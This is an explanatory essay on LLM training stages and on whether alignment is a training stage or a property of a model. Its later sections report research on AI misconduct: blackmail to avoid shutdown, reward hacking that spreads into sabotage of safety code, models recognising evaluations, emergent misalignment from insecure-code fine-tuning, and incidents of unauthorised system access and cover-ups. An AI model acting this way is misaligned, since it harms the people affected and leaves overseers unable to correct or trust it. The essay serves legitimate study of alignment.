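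Reinforcement learning has a different objective, but researchers have started to use it earlier. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* proposes a stage before post-training that combines it with next-token prediction. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests mixing mid-training data into the reinforcement learning updates. The combined training did better on tests of generalisation than running the stages separately at almost every compute budget. If developers adopt it, the training run will have no point at which mid-training stops and post-training starts.

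*Data size* doesn't give a usable boundary either, because no single threshold would sort the stages correctly across companies. Singhal and colleagues used up to 100 billion tokens for SFT alone, nearly four times as many as PRISM used for all of mid-training and ten times what OpenAI added for Harvey. Within NVIDIA's recipe, SFT is still smaller than mid-training, which uses 500 billion tokens.

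The remaining way to distinguish the two stages is by purpose. On this view, mid-training builds knowledge and skills, and post-training teaches the model how to respond. But their data now overlaps. Runwal and colleagues put chat conversations into mid-training, along with examples written for Tülu 3's SFT and a dataset named Nemotron Post-Training. NVIDIA's mid-training includes agent records in the same chat template as its SFT data. The company saves its best records for SFT and uses the rest earlier.

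These records, the part of mid-training that most resembled SFT, made up only 10 percent of NVIDIA's mix but seem to have produced most of the benefit. In an early experiment, the smaller model scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Verified after full SFT with no mid-training. Mid-training without agent records raised the score to 60.5, and adding them raised it to 63.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. They also didn't test whether the same tokens would have worked as well in a longer SFT stage.

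Since none of these tests settles the matter, people classify mid-training differently. Lambert counts "everything close to and after the end of pretraining" as post-training, and explicitly includes mid-training. Tu and colleagues and Mo and colleagues treat it as a separate stage. Microsoft AI puts it in the chapter on pretraining, and uses "base model" for the result of 30 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 3.55 trillion of mid-training. Under Lambert's definition, more than a tenth of those tokens would count as post-training, even though the model would be the same.

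A list of a stage's training data is more informative than the stage's name. About 65 percent of NVIDIA's mid-training mix was ordinary software material, such as code repositories, proposed changes and build logs, and another 20 percent was text from pretraining. The term "base model" can also mislead, because a model released under that name after mid-training may already have learned from thousands of conversations with an assistant.

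### How large post-training has become

InstructGPT's post-training took little computation by any definition. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second.) Together, the two steps used 1.8 percent as much computation as pretraining, nearly six times the estimate by Davidson and colleagues.

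The 5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 is a share of GPU hours. An hour of reinforcement learning usually involves fewer calculations than an hour of pretraining, because the model spends much of it generating responses, which uses the chips less efficiently. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their top speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and SFT. At the midpoints of these ranges, DeepSeek's share of the calculations is about 2.6 percent, not far above InstructGPT's.

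Cursor gave a much larger figure in March 2026 for its coding model Composer 2, which builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

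Whether post-training therefore accounts for three quarters of Composer 2 depends on where post-training begins. Cursor's training included continued pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning, and Robinson's figure doesn't separate them. The share is about 75 percent under Lambert's broad definition and lower, by an unknown amount, under Tu and colleagues' definition. The same problem affects Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that a launch graphic showed Cursor's share as about 85 percent. The text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives no percentage but describes both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

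*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best way to split a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Somewhat different splits would have given nearly the same results.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds a less steady trend in a simplified mathematical model of training. Pretraining gets the largest share of the budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. Composer 2's three quarters is far from either result, but Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining, so Cursor only had to decide how much more training was worth doing.

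## What follows from treating alignment as a training stage

"Alignment" can mean a stage of training, such as SFT followed by RLHF, or a property of the finished model. A model has this property if it behaves as its developers intend, including in situations they never trained or tested it on. Developers can confirm from training records that the stage took place, but they need evidence about the model's behaviour to show that it is aligned. Any set of tests covers only a small part of what people will use the model for.

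### Good scores and good behaviour

When OpenAI described GPT-4, it wrote that its models could still be "brittle on unsafe inputs" after RLHF. They sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and sometimes refused harmless requests, such as a question about where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributed some of these failures to incomplete instructions for the people who compared responses. It also had GPT-4 itself sort responses using a written rubric, which provided an additional reward for refusing dangerous requests and answering safe ones. The released model complied with disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) still worked.

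Even a perfect score on an alignment test can be misleading. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalled that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score was poor evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on material that resembled one of its tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied agentic misalignment, harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. In one fictional scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to stop a company from shutting it down. After training on invented dilemmas with a similar structure, Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail. The blackmail rate alone would not have shown that, in situations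 far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

Treating alignment as a stage suits a division of labour in which one team receives a nearly finished model and aligns it before release. That team controls its own examples and rewards, but not the pretraining data or what other teams train the model to do. Close to release, it also has little time to fix a problem that began earlier.

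Claude 4 shows how a mismatch can arise between a model's safety training and its use, whoever does the work. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, which had been enough when people used models mainly for chat but wasn't enough for a model that also worked as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the blackmail. In a later experiment, they added descriptions of tools to the same harmful requests, and behaviour in the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the task.

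### Whether post-training only selects

How much a late training stage can achieve depends partly on whether it adds anything new. On one view, it mostly selects from behaviour the model learned in pretraining. Schulman gives a version of this view, in which post-training narrows a base model's many possible personas to one.

As an example, Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email, because they were playing an assistant and an assistant might say that. OpenAI added a small number of examples, about 30 as Schulman remembered it, in which the model explained that it lacked such abilities. The correction carried over to abilities the examples hadn't covered. Similarly, a model fine-tuned only in English would usually act as an assistant in Spanish too. Thirty examples can't contain much new knowledge, so they probably adjusted a character the model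 could already play.

In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert traces this idea to September 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a base model simulates many characters and is none of them. That December, a Twitter user drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, with RLHF as a small smiley-face mask in one of its tentacles. The drawing became a popular meme, but it doesn't settle what is behind the mask. Lambert asks whether post-training conceals a stable agent, selects one of many personas, or constructs a persona in a system that has no single self. Anthropic has since published a "persona selection model", a theory of why training tends to produce human-like assistants.

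Several results from 2023 supported the selection view. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, and OpenAI concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 SFT examples. They proposed the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

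Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis token by token. They had a tuned model such as Llama 2 Chat write a response, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 percent. Most of the exceptions concerned style or safety, such as "However" and "cannot". The team then prompted untuned base models with general instructions and three sample answers. On a varied set of 1,000 instructions, the prompted base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the tuned versions.

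The token percentages are less conclusive than they look, because the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words at every position. A response that begins "I cannot" continues very differently from one that begins "Sure". In a 200-token response, the remaining 7.8 percent is about 16 tokens where the base model would probably have written something else.

GPT-4's results were also mixed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did much better after RLHF, although OpenAI hadn't checked whether its post-training data contained the test's questions.

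Lambert accepts part of the selection view. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, since a team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. The Allen Institute for AI raised its small OLMoE model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of pretraining the same.

But Lambert thinks the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is wrong. Training on a thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat tests, but the gains don't always carry over to harder skills. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can teach a base model to reason at length and do better on a range of other reasoning tests. Lambert expects that as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computation, the idea that post-training only draws out existing ability will hold just for light post-training.

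One way to test whether reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely is to give models many attempts at each problem. If it does, a base model with enough attempts should solve whatever the trained model can. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly that. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts.

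In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer, over 2,000 steps, on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. But the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show that a raw base model would gain as much. In the PRISM experiments, most base models that skipped mid-training made almost no progress on competition mathematics.

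For smaller amounts of fine-tuning, the selection view still looks sound. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in base models with those in versions that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have hidden or misaligned behaviour. The fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. The paper also examines "unlearning", which, like "alignment", is a procedure named after its goal. Unlearning is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, but most of the methods tested appear to hide it instead.

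### What further training can damage

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI found that post-training hurt its calibration significantly.

A simple case shows why this can happen. Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two options, A and B, and A is right 70 percent of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss under next-token prediction is

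−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p is 0.7, so training makes the model's confidence match the facts. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 1, so the model learns to choose A every time with complete confidence. A KL penalty limits the change but doesn't remove the incentive. OpenAI didn't say what caused GPT-4's loss of calibration, which may have had other causes as well.

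Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment well beyond the behavior in its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example expressing hostility to humans or giving harmful advice, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

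In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the problem, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model apparently generalised from the kind of assistant that the examples implied, one that secretly harms its users. This fits the persona account well. The result also means that a small amount of later training aimed at something else can undo a model's alignment.

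Betley and colleagues chose harmful training data, but a similar effect can arise from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then ran reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned in general, though nothing in the training had rewarded that. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

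The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts, but its misalignment persisted in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the alignment stage had succeeded. Changing the prompt used during reinforcement learning worked better. When the prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but its misalignment in other settings fell by 75 to 90 percent.

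### Starting before post-training

If models draw on personas from pretraining, developers could try to improve those personas. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The first had ordinary web text. For the second, the team filtered out most documents about AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

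Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as a way to avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, in percent.

| Training text about AI | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
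|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

A model choosing at random would score 50 percent, so the first model's 45 percent may reflect confusion as much as any tendency to misbehave. The rise to 51 percent is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse, especially as it didn't carry over to other situations. The fall to 9 percent did carry over, and it is far too large to dismiss as confusion.

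The team then gave all four models identical SFT and DPO. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9 percent of the time. The comparison puts post-training at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its more than 170,000 safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covered behaviors such as deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues also didn't try RLVR, and they trained each model only once. The documents lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2 to 4 points and did not protect against emergent misalignment.

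Anthropic has used a similar method on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents, then on chat examples, and in some experiments added reinforcement learning afterward. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Others were stories about AIs behaving admirably and were not written around the blackmail test. With the best mix, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. All of this would count as post-training under Lambert's definition, but the document step has more in common with mid-training because it uses next-token prediction on ordinary-looking text.

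The researchers suspected that Claude 4 had treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction typically would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character more than to AIs in general. Even after the new training, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think".

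The content of the chat examples mattered too. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of tests, averaged over three scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant avoided similar misconduct lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the *user* faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice, lowered it to about 1 percent and produced better results on a broader assessment.

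The benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning that used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would survive a long run on code, where a model might learn to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't prevent such cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that teaching models the content of such a document before alignment training improves how they generalise from that training.

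Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, was less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and Lindsey's team investigates failures, so it sees more of them than a typical user would. But Lindsey mentions actual failures, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

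The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on examples of the desired behaviour, generalised badly. They found data that worked better for one family of problems, but their tests can't rule out other families.

### Why developers keep a late stage

Late training takes much less computing time to repeat. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. They also tried adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only at the end, during 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining after the usual 550 billion. If time scales with the number of tokens, that step would take less than 40 hours. After the same post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen such documents throughout.

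When a training stage is small, researchers can also repeat it to find out which parts of a method work. The advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why* came to only 3 million tokens, so the team could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different preparation step each time. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

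Some failures are also hard to measure before post-training. Tice and colleagues could ask base models multiple-choice questions, but their models couldn't do the long tasks with tools that would make a more realistic test. Developers may discover a problem only after pretraining. Anthropic had finished pretraining Sonnet 4 before it published the blackmail scenario, but could still reduce the model's blackmail rate without repeating pretraining.
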